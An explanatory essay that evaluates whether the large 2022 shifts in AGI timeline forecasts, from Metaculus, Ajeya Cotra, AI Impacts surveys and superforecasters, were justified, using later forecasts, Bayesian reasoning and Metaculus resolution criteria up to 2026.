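# Were the 2022 AGI timeline updates right? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

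## What forecasters changed in 2022

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, not just one, such as chess or translation. Computer scientists have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s, and their predictions about AI have been both too early and too late. According to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, a chapter on a futurist website, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2014 AI researchers thought the board game Go would take about another ten years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol less than two years later.

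Forecasters today usually give a timeline for AGI, which is a probability distribution over the year it arrives. Most people quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. A forecast with a median of 2040 gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives later than that or never, so the absence of AGI in 2026 does not refute it.

In 2022 several of the best-known AGI timelines moved earlier, some by more than a decade. Most of these changes came in spring and summer, when large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) still interested mainly specialists. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November.

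Not all of these timelines concern AGI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. AGI is defined by what a system can do and TAI by its effect on the world, so either could come without the other. As Hadshar (2023) points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, machines that only complement people on some tasks could be transformative, and a system could pass a fixed list of AGI tests yet leave the economy much as it was. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, warned that Cotra's forecast was for a far more transformative system than the one in the most popular public forecast.

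### The results that forecasters cited

At the end of March 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, a model four times its size, using the same amount of training computation, because DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text. This meant that laboratories had been building networks too large for their data and could get more out of the computers they already had.

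Google's PaLM followed within a week. The 540-billion-parameter model could explain jokes and work through multi-step problems from a few examples, and the gains from size showed no sign of running out. Two days later, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into detailed pictures. In May, DeepMind's Gato showed that a single network could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did many of these things only moderately well. At the end of June, Google presented Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. It solved about half the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions on which earlier language models had scored under 10%.

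These results could support earlier or later dates, depending on the forecaster's method. Earlier research had implied that a network ten times larger needs about six times as much data, while Chinchilla implied that it needs ten times as much. Cotra set the size of the network by analogy with the human brain and then estimated how much training it would need, so for her the finding was a reason for a later date. Someone who instead estimated when a given level of performance would become affordable could see it as a reason for an earlier one.

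The announcements of early April caused some alarm. A post on the forum LessWrong, *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), called on the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds much work on AI risk, to treat the situation as urgent. It gave a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous systems were three to seven years away and listed PaLM and DALL-E 2 among the week's evidence, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022). The author retracted the post as rash on 10 April, but stood by the probabilities and still thought the news had shortened timelines across the field.

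Many people in that community changed their minds without giving a number. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, read the opinions of dozens of people who now expected AGI much sooner and found that they almost never said how soon. We can now judge only the updates from people and groups who wrote down dates.

### How far each forecast moved

The most quoted AGI dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a community median. Of its two AGI questions, the weak AGI question asks when one system will first pass four tests, covering conversation, language puzzles, school mathematics and a video game. The general AI question sets a harder list that includes assembling a model car. Several people noted the medians as they changed, including Leong (2022) in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The Decoder's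 *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* looked back at the changes a year later.

Cotra published her new median in August, and *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported it the same week. Two larger groups also made forecasts that year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) polled machine-learning researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics.

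| Forecast | What it dates | Earlier median | Median in 2022 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | One system that passes four tests | 2032 (August 2020); 2047 (October 2021) | 2036 (12 April); 2028 (31 October) | Leong; Hadshar |
| Metaculus, general AI question | One system that passes harder tests, including robotics | Mid-2057 (about a year before spring 2023) | 2045 (20 April); 2040 (31 October) | The Decoder; Gaensbauer; Hadshar |
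| Cotra | TAI | About 2050 (2020) | About 2040 (August) | Stein-Perlman |
| Machine-learning researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 (2016 survey) | 2059 (June to August) | AI Impacts |
| Superforecasters | "Advanced AI": one system that passes four tests, harder than the weak AGI question's | None | 2060 (31 October) | Hadshar |

The weak AGI median fell nineteen years in the twelve months or so after October 2021, but it ended only four years below its August 2020 level. Much of the 2022 drop therefore reversed a drift towards later dates over the previous year. The median was even less stable at the start. The Decoder gives 2050 as the figure for early 2020, when only about twenty people had forecast, and the median fell to 2032 shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, then the largest language model. A commenter on Leong's post wondered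 whether the date had then moved later because no GPT-4 followed, and dropped again because forecasters saw PaLM as its equivalent. This is a guess, but it fits the dates, and it suggests that forecasters reacted more to the presence or absence of news than a settled view of the trend would warrant.

The order of events also limits how much any one result can explain. The median was 2042 before the April announcements, 2036 by 12 April and 2032 by 20 April, so ten of the fourteen years it lost in 2022 came off before DeepMind published Gato. Transpolitica then recorded a median of October 2028 in June. Gato probably contributed to this later drop because of the question's resolution criteria (the written conditions that settle a question). One forecaster had doubted that anyone would build a single system to handle both language and video games, since researchers might never take an interest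 in the combination. Gato handled both, and this forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. That was a sensible response to the criteria, but it is rather weak evidence of how close machines were to human ability in general.

Some of the fall in the median may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. A comment under Leong's post counted 284 forecasters on the question a month earlier and 354 by 12 April, a rise of 25%. By June there were 497. If the newcomers already held shorter timelines, their arrival alone would have lowered the median. Another commenter noted that they joined during a burst of attention, and that the question involved no money and some social pressure. The commenter could not tell thoughtful updates from people following a crowd. Separating the effect of newcomers from that of changed minds would require individual forecasters'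 predictions through the spring, which the medians do not show.

Published medians for the general AI question differ widely, very likely because they refer to different months. Hadshar gives 2040 for 31 October 2022, while The Decoder, writing in 2023, puts the figure "a year ago" at mid-2057. The Decoder's article mentions GPT-4, so it dates from spring 2023 or later. It also puts the weak AGI question a year earlier at October 2042, exactly where that question stood before the April drop, so the mid-2057 figure should date from the same time. Later readings were 2045 on 20 April (in a reply to Gaensbauer), April 2038 in June (according to Transpolitica), and 2039 on 11 October (in a review of timelines by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI). Roser also gives 2040 for November, after a fall he put at about a decade, which is on the low side. The general AI median therefore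 fell some nineteen years between early spring and June, then rose by about two. Minerva, which appeared at the end of June, had no visible effect on it.

Metaculus had also asked its users to predict this movement. In July 2020 it opened question 4815, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), about the date that the site's best forecasters would give for AGI two years later. It resolved to June 2030. That date most likely refers to the weak AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which had been open since January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August, five weeks after 4815. June 2030 is also much closer to the weak question's median in the summer of 2022 than to the general question's.

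The 81 people who forecast on question 4815 had a median of May 2035, and the middle half of their distribution ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The answer was earlier than May 2031. Some of the forecasts must have been old, because the question closed on 26 April 2022 and a forecast on Metaculus stands until its owner changes it. Even so, these people were trying to predict other forecasters' estimates, and they did not expect those estimates to move this far.

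### Cotra's update

Cotra gave more than a median. In 2020 she had put 15% on TAI by 2036 and 50% by 2050. Her new figures were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. One can express the size of such a change in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the new evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. For TAI by 2036 her odds rose from 15/85 to 35/65, or from about 0.18 to 0.54. What she had seen and thought through in two years therefore counted as about three times likelier in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 than in one where it does not. For 2050 the ratio was only 1.5. Measured this way the update was moderate, and it fell mostly on the nearer years.

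Cotra's update also differed in kind from the Metaculus drop. She presented it as a summary of gradual changes over two years and said that no sharp recent change had prompted it. Part of the update came from a lower bar rather than from evidence of faster progress. Her definition's wording stayed the same, but she had earlier pictured a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, and now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough.

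Readers objected that the yearly probability of TAI in Cotra's new distribution fell too steeply, given how unsure she was of the date. It dropped from nearly 4% in the late 2030s to only 1% in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training runs was rising fast from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades, so the chance of TAI in any one year should be highest while spending was growing quickly. She acknowledged that the exact numbers were rough and expected them to keep changing.

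### Those who kept later dates

Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences, 17% of those it contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of what the survey calls high-level machine intelligence by 2059, compared with 2061 in a nearly identical 2016 survey. The time remaining until that date fell from 45 years to 37, but six years of that drop came from the time that passed between the surveys.

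Respondents were forecasting when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopted them. That high bar explains part of the gap between 2059 and the Metaculus dates. It does not explain why the date hardly changed, because the 2016 respondents answered the same question. However, the two samples were made up of different people, and a low response rate could have biased the results. Epoch AI suggested that researchers with shorter timelines might have been more likely to reply.

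How much the events of 2022 changed the superforecasters' timelines is unknown, because there was no earlier forecast of theirs to compare with. Hadshar describes their forecasts as the first on AI timelines that superforecasters had made with an incentive for accuracy. The tournament recorded their views as of 31 October. It asked about "advanced AI", which had to pass tests harder than those of the weak AGI question and easier than those of the general AI question. On that day, Metaculus forecast 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI, so anyone who shared its outlook would have put advanced AI between those dates. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Specialists from several fields in the same tournament gave 2046 for the same question.

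The superforecasters were even more sceptical about nearer dates. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, their median forecasts were 13% for AGI by 2070 and 3.8% for TAI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, and TAI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. That definition of TAI is far narrower than Cotra's, so the 3.8% is not directly comparable with her forecast.

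The superforecasters' answers depended a good deal on how the question was worded. About 26% gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within fifty years. Since two versions of nearly the same question produced such different results, a difference of a few years between any two groups' forecasts may not reflect a real disagreement.

### Direction, size and reasons

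Whether these forecasters were right to change their timelines in 2022 is three separate questions, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another.

The move was in the right direction if AI since 2022 has developed more as the new dates implied than as the old ones did. The answer can depend on which old date is used. A Metaculus user who went from 2047 to 2028 and one who had said 2032 all along ended up with similar forecasts, but only the first made a large update that later evidence could support.

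Nearly all the median dates still lie ahead, so the size of the update has to be judged by nearer-term probabilities and by how the same forecasters later revised their views. For 2030, Epoch AI's table gives 29% for the Metaculus general AI question in October 2022 and 15% for Cotra. These figures should be compared with the superforecasters' 1% for Bostrom's affirmation only with care, since each uses a different definition. Forecasters may well have been right to move their dates earlier even if some moved them too far, or if even the boldest didn't move them far enough.

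Another question is whether forecasters had good reasons for their updates. A forecaster can reach a sound date by copying others, using a weaker definition of AGI or extending a trend that later breaks, and can reach a bad date through careful argument. The reasons are easier to check than the dates because many of them rested on predictions about the years just after 2022, such as that larger training runs would keep producing better models or that companies would keep spending more on them.

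## How the same forecasts moved after 2022

Many of the people who gave dates in 2022 have made new forecasts since, and others have answered the same questions, with up to four more years of evidence. If the 2022 updates were too large, we would expect these later forecasts to have partly reversed them, and if they were too small, to have moved further in the same direction. To interpret the changes, we first need to know how much the absence of AGI so far counts against a forecast, and how a median date should shift as time passes.

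### What the absence of AGI proves so far

No AI system has yet had an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. To see how far this counts against Cotra's 2022 update, we need the chance that her forecast gave to TAI arriving by now. She gave 15% by 2030. The simplest assumption is that every year carries the same chance, provided TAI has not already arrived. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the 15% covers about 8.4 years, which comes to 1.9% a year and 8% by December 2026. Her 2020 forecast of 15% by 2036 works out at 1% a year, or 4% for the period from August 2022 to December 2026. The likelihood ratio of the new forecast to the old one, given that TAI has not arrived, is

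(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.96.

Someone who found the two forecasts equally credible in August 2022 should now favour the older one only slightly, by 51 to 49. The assumptions make little difference. If "by 2030" means by the start of 2030, the likelihood ratio of the new forecast to the old is 0.95. If the yearly chance rises through the decade, less of the 15% falls before 2027 and the ratio moves closer to 1. Even if TAI had not arrived by 2036, a date by which the new forecast gave it a 35% chance and the old one 15%, the ratio would be 0.65/0.85, or 0.76.

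The absence of general AI so far is also only weak evidence against bolder forecasts. In October 2022 Metaculus users gave a 29% chance of general AI by 2030, which on the same assumption implies about a 16% chance by now. That leaves about an 84% chance of no general AI by now, compared with nearly 100% for a sceptic who had given it practically no chance, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.84.

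A forecast looks worse if it put a lot of probability on years that have since passed without the event. In 2023 the median on Metaculus's weak AGI question reached January 2026. The question was still open on a page saved between July and October 2026, so the 2023 forecast gave less than even odds to what happened. By this measure, the 2023 forecasts have done worse than those from 2022. However, an open question does not prove that no system could pass, since somebody also has to run the tests.

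### How a forecast should move

A forecaster who expects to say 40% next year should say 40% today, because whatever justifies the later figure is already in view. For a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, this gives a simple rule:

probability today = average of the probabilities one might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance. There is a one-in-three chance of impressive results next year, which would raise the forecast to 50%, and a two-in-three chance of dull ones, which would lower it to 20%. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 30%. A good forecast can move a lot, but its possible moves should average out to zero in this way. A long run of moves in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster kept reacting too little to the news. It doesn't prove this, because a series of real surprises would produce the same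 run, and there has been only one history of AI to learn from.

A median date should move later as time passes without the event. If every year carries the same chance, a median ten years away will still be ten years away next year. If the forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median can move later by more than a year each year. The weak AGI question illustrates this without any assumption about yearly chances. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by September 2025, 50% by 11 December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. Suppose someone accepted those figures and had since learned only that the question was still open on 11 December 2026. Their new median would be October 2029, because that date splits the remaining probability in half. It would have moved almost three years later in two years, without any bad news about AI.

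So if a median stays at the same calendar date for several years, something must have offset the slip.

### The two Metaculus questions since 2022

Most of the later medians come from saved copies of the Metaculus pages. Two more come from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that writes about AI, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site that stores copies of forecasting pages. Where the copies include it, the table also gives the middle half of the distribution, from the date when the forecast probability reaches 25% to the date when it reaches 75%.

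| Date of reading | Weak AGI question | General AI question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | | Metaculus |
| About February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
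| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) | Metaculus (weak); Metaculus (general) |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |

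On the weak AGI question, the large drop in the median in 2022 has lasted, and the newest median is within about a year of the one from October 2022. The median fell by roughly another two years in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but most of that smaller drop had reversed by October 2025.

After allowing for elapsed time, the 2022 forecast looks slightly cautious, if anything. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of AGI every year and gave a median of 2028 in October 2022 would now give 2032. The actual median is about five years earlier, which implies that Metaculus users have seen more progress than they expected in 2022. The December 2024 forecast supports a similar conclusion. Under the same assumption, its median should have moved to about mid-2029 by the time of the newest copy, but users gave September 2027.

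Some of this may come from old forecasts that people never updated, which keep the median too early. The newest saved copy of the page puts a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, less than three months after the page was saved. Probably few people who looked at the question that summer thought it had even a one-in-four chance of resolving that soon.

The general AI median moved differently. It fell from 2040 to October 2031 within months of the end of October 2022, so the 2022 update looks too small on this question. Since then it has moved up and down between 2030 and 2033, and the newest value is eleven months earlier than the one from 2023. (80,000 Hours gives July 2031 for the start of 2025, over a year later than the saved copy from about then. The copy may hold an older value, but both dates are within that range.) The furthest date since 2023, November 2033, is still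 more than six years earlier than the 2022 median.

The gap between the forecast dates for the two questions has also shrunk. In October 2022, users expected about twelve years between a system that could pass the weak tests and one that could pass the harder set. They now expect a little over three. Much of the change after 2022 was therefore in users' views of how much work remains after the first milestone, which the spring 2022 updates had left largely unchanged.

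The weak AGI median fell from 2047 to 2026 between October 2021 and 2023. Anyone who noticed this drift partway through and bet that it would continue would have done well at first, but the bet would have failed from 2023 onwards. The long fall is a reasonable sign that users reacted too slowly to the evidence in 2021 and 2022, but there is no sign of a lasting bias in either direction.

The number of forecasters on the weak AGI question also grew, from 747 when The Decoder reported on it in 2023 to 1,554 in December 2024 and about 1,800 in 2026, so newcomers may again account for some of the change in the forecast.

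### The swing of 2025

According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for general AI moved two years and four months later during 2025. In 2026 it moved earlier by more than that. These shifts began with reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to work through long chains of steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced its first two, o1 and o3, in late 2024. They could solve mathematics and programming problems that earlier systems could not, and the heads of the leading laboratories talked of AGI within a few years.

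According to 80,000 Hours, training models on problems with checkable answers made them much better at mathematics and code, but mostly did not make them good at messier work, as enthusiasts had hoped it would. They still could not reliably book a flight, for example. Analysts also came to think that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think about each question. Going from no thinking time to a minute took little computation, but there are not enough chips in the world to repeat that step many times. Reinforcement learning also turned out to need enormous amounts of computation, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right.

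AI progress did not slow down in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged it by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For software tasks at 50% success, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for much faster growth, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, but that did not happen. Forecasters can push their timelines later even while progress accelerates, if they had expected it to accelerate more.

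The dates also moved later partly because time passed. With a long-tailed forecast, a year without AGI should push the median back by a year or a little more, so at most sixteen months of the move on the general AI question reflects a change of mind. On the weak AGI question, users may not have lost any confidence. Their median moved back ten months between December 2024 and October 2025, to October 2027. Interpolating between the quartiles of the December forecast shows that elapsed time alone would have pushed it later than that, to the first half of 2028.

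The mood reversed in early 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day in February, and many programmers took up coding agents (models that use tools and take many actions in sequence). 80,000 Hours had recorded its account of the pessimism weeks before, and added a note that both swings had probably gone too far. It doubted that progress in the underlying technology had sped up, and suggested that models had instead become good enough to be worth using at work.

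The swings of 2025 and 2026 moved the general AI median by two or three years each way, compared with seventeen years for the updates of 2022. The later swings therefore matter less for judging the 2022 updates than the attention they received would suggest.

### Researchers, superforecasters and a fixed panel

AI researchers' forecasts hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but they changed soon afterwards. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Most of the questions were the same as in the 2022 survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. That is thirteen years earlier than the 2022 result, which the later paper gives as 2060 rather than 2059. "Every task" includes physical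 work, as thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey*.

The survey had a second question about human-level AI, on the full automation of labour, and respondents gave much later dates for it. AI Impacts reported that the expected dates for human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question. The wording affects the answers so much, as it did with the superforecasters in 2022, that the exact years are not very reliable. The direction is more reliable, because the wording stayed the same and both answers moved earlier. However, the 2023 sample came from six conferences and the 2022 sample from two, so the change in respondents could explain part of the shift. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

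In 2023 the researchers shortened their timelines, as Metaculus users had done a year earlier. The researchers had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 by then, so their update is only weak evidence of whether PaLM and Chinchilla were good grounds for updating. It does show that the next round of evidence led a different group to update in the same direction.

The most recent large survey gives much later dates than Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now polls a standing panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update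 Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

News reports tend to omit the condition that the event happens at all. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance that it happens and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance by 2050. Their other conditional answers, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become 20% and 60%. A person who held all of these median answers would give the event a 50% chance of happening only by the late 2050s.

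For superforecasters, the same calculation gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In October 2022, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The two questions define AGI differently, and many of the forecasters are probably different too, but both questions depend on human judges accepting that AGI has arrived. If the two are roughly comparable, superforecasters' confidence in AGI by mid-century has about doubled. That would support the direction of the 2022 updates, but it gives much less support to a date like 2028 or 2030.

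The panel data also make it possible to separate changes of opinion from changes in who is answering, which Metaculus medians do not. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology comparable to electricity and 9 one comparable to agriculture. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of the whole group, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point. These shifts are small for a period in which commentators described timelines as collapsing, and they suggest that online discussion exaggerates how much informed people change their minds.

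In an earlier case, Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records, made forecasts in late 2022 and January 2023 with nearly the same people. They first put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 32%, and their January figures were somewhat higher. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the 2023 forecast as about 28% by 2030. If the yearly chance is constant, that implies about 15% by December 2026, so the lack of AGI so far is only weak evidence against the forecast.

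### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed record of how its forecasters' views changed this year. The group produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, forecast several milestones. The nearest is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In 2025, they corrected their modelling, which moved their dates one to two years later. They had left out, or underestimated, how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

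In 2026 the dates reversed direction and moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the Automated Coder medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

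One of their August methods starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. That earlier date depends heavily on employees' own estimates of how much faster they work.

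The largest change came in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of the group now expect that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers, will arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 50%. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

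Forecasters should update a lot when they see something they had given less than a 4% chance, so the size of the jump is not a fault in itself. But the new dates depend heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group's own extrapolations range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and it published quickly, with a warning about possible errors. By the drift rule, several moves in the same direction within a year also suggest that the group was too slow to take the evidence into account in its forecasts at the start of 2026. It moved its dates in the opposite direction in 2025, which makes a permanent tendency to move them earlier less likely.

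This record favours the 2022 updates, but it is limited in scope. The people who now expect AGI soonest include some who have thought about it longest, and in 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier in response to the evidence. The record isn't independent evidence of what Metaculus users or Cotra should have concluded from the results of 2022.

### Did forecasters copy one another?

These later forecasts are less independent than they look, so counting each as separate confirmation of the 2022 updates would overstate the evidence. Suppose ten people each move their date two years earlier after reading a paper, and then another two years because the other nine have moved. Their median has shifted by four years on evidence that supports a shift of only two, and a newcomer who sees ten people in agreement may move further still.

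Some forecasters have said openly that other people's forecasts influence theirs. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) explained that December why he had moved to a median of 2047 for TAI, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% in a year or an event of similar significance. One reason was that almost everyone else had updated, and he still gave this some weight after adjusting for what he called the bandwagon effect. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months instead of the 3.6 months the surveys implied, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts readers might otherwise treat as a check on his. Metaculus users are also not a random sample, because people who answer questions about AGI tend to be unusually interested in AI.

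Deference is often sensible, because other people may know something you do not, but it does harm when readers then count the same evidence several times. It is impossible to measure directly how much of the 2022 movement came from deference, but copying without new evidence should produce overshoots that later reverse. The weak AGI median did overshoot by about two years in 2023. It had fallen by nineteen years in the twelve months before that, however, and forecasters have kept nearly all of that fall for four years.

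The forecasters also agree less than the objection implies. Metaculus users forecast general AI in 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would reach a 50% chance of their own AGI milestone in the late 2050s, so the forecasters can't all be following the same crowd.

Forecasts that have already resolved provide better evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue with what happened over eighteen months. Experts, superforecasters and the public had mostly expected slower progress. If they had been carried away by excitement, they should have expected faster progress than occurred. Todd has argued for short timelines and picked the comparisons, though he also scored his own forecasts and found about half of them too slow. His results are weaker support for AGI dates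 than for capability forecasts, because most of the same forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and TAI, as Cotra and Barnett define it, depends on such effects.

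## Which Metaculus criteria have been met

The resolution criteria for the two Metaculus questions are more concrete than the median forecast dates, which reflect what people believe. Each criterion describes something an AI system either can or cannot do, so checking them one by one shows how many of the capabilities forecasters were waiting for in 2022 now exist.

Both questions require one "unified" system to meet every criterion. For example, the system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or identify objects while it plays a game or builds a model. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to rule out a collection of specialised programs joined together, not to add a test of introspection.

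| Question | Clause | Best evidence | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests | March 2025 | Disputed |
| Weak AGI | Score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | GPT-4 scored 87.5%, and later models are far stronger | March 2023 | Very likely met |
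| Weak AGI | Reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, from images of the pages alone, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile | March 2023 | Score met; training-data condition probably not |
| Weak AGI | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, with standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Claude finished a different game, Pokémon Red | May 2026 | Not shown |
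| General AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Only much shorter, text-only tests | March 2025 | Not shown |
| General AI | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | Language models controlled several simpler robots | July 2026 | Not shown |
| General AI | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Reasoning models averaged over 90% | 2024 | Average met; every subject unclear |
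| General AI | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single answer to each | Models solve much harder problems | 2026 | Very likely met |
| Both | Do all of this with one unified system | Single models now handle text, images and games | 2026 | Not shown |

### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest founded in 1990. Judges exchanged typed messages with a program and a hidden person and tried to tell which was which. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal each year. The silver medal was for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in a text conversation, and no program ever won it.

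Loebner died in 2016 and the last contest took place in 2019, so no system can win the medal now. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The weak AGI clause still applies because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody has to decide what that type was.

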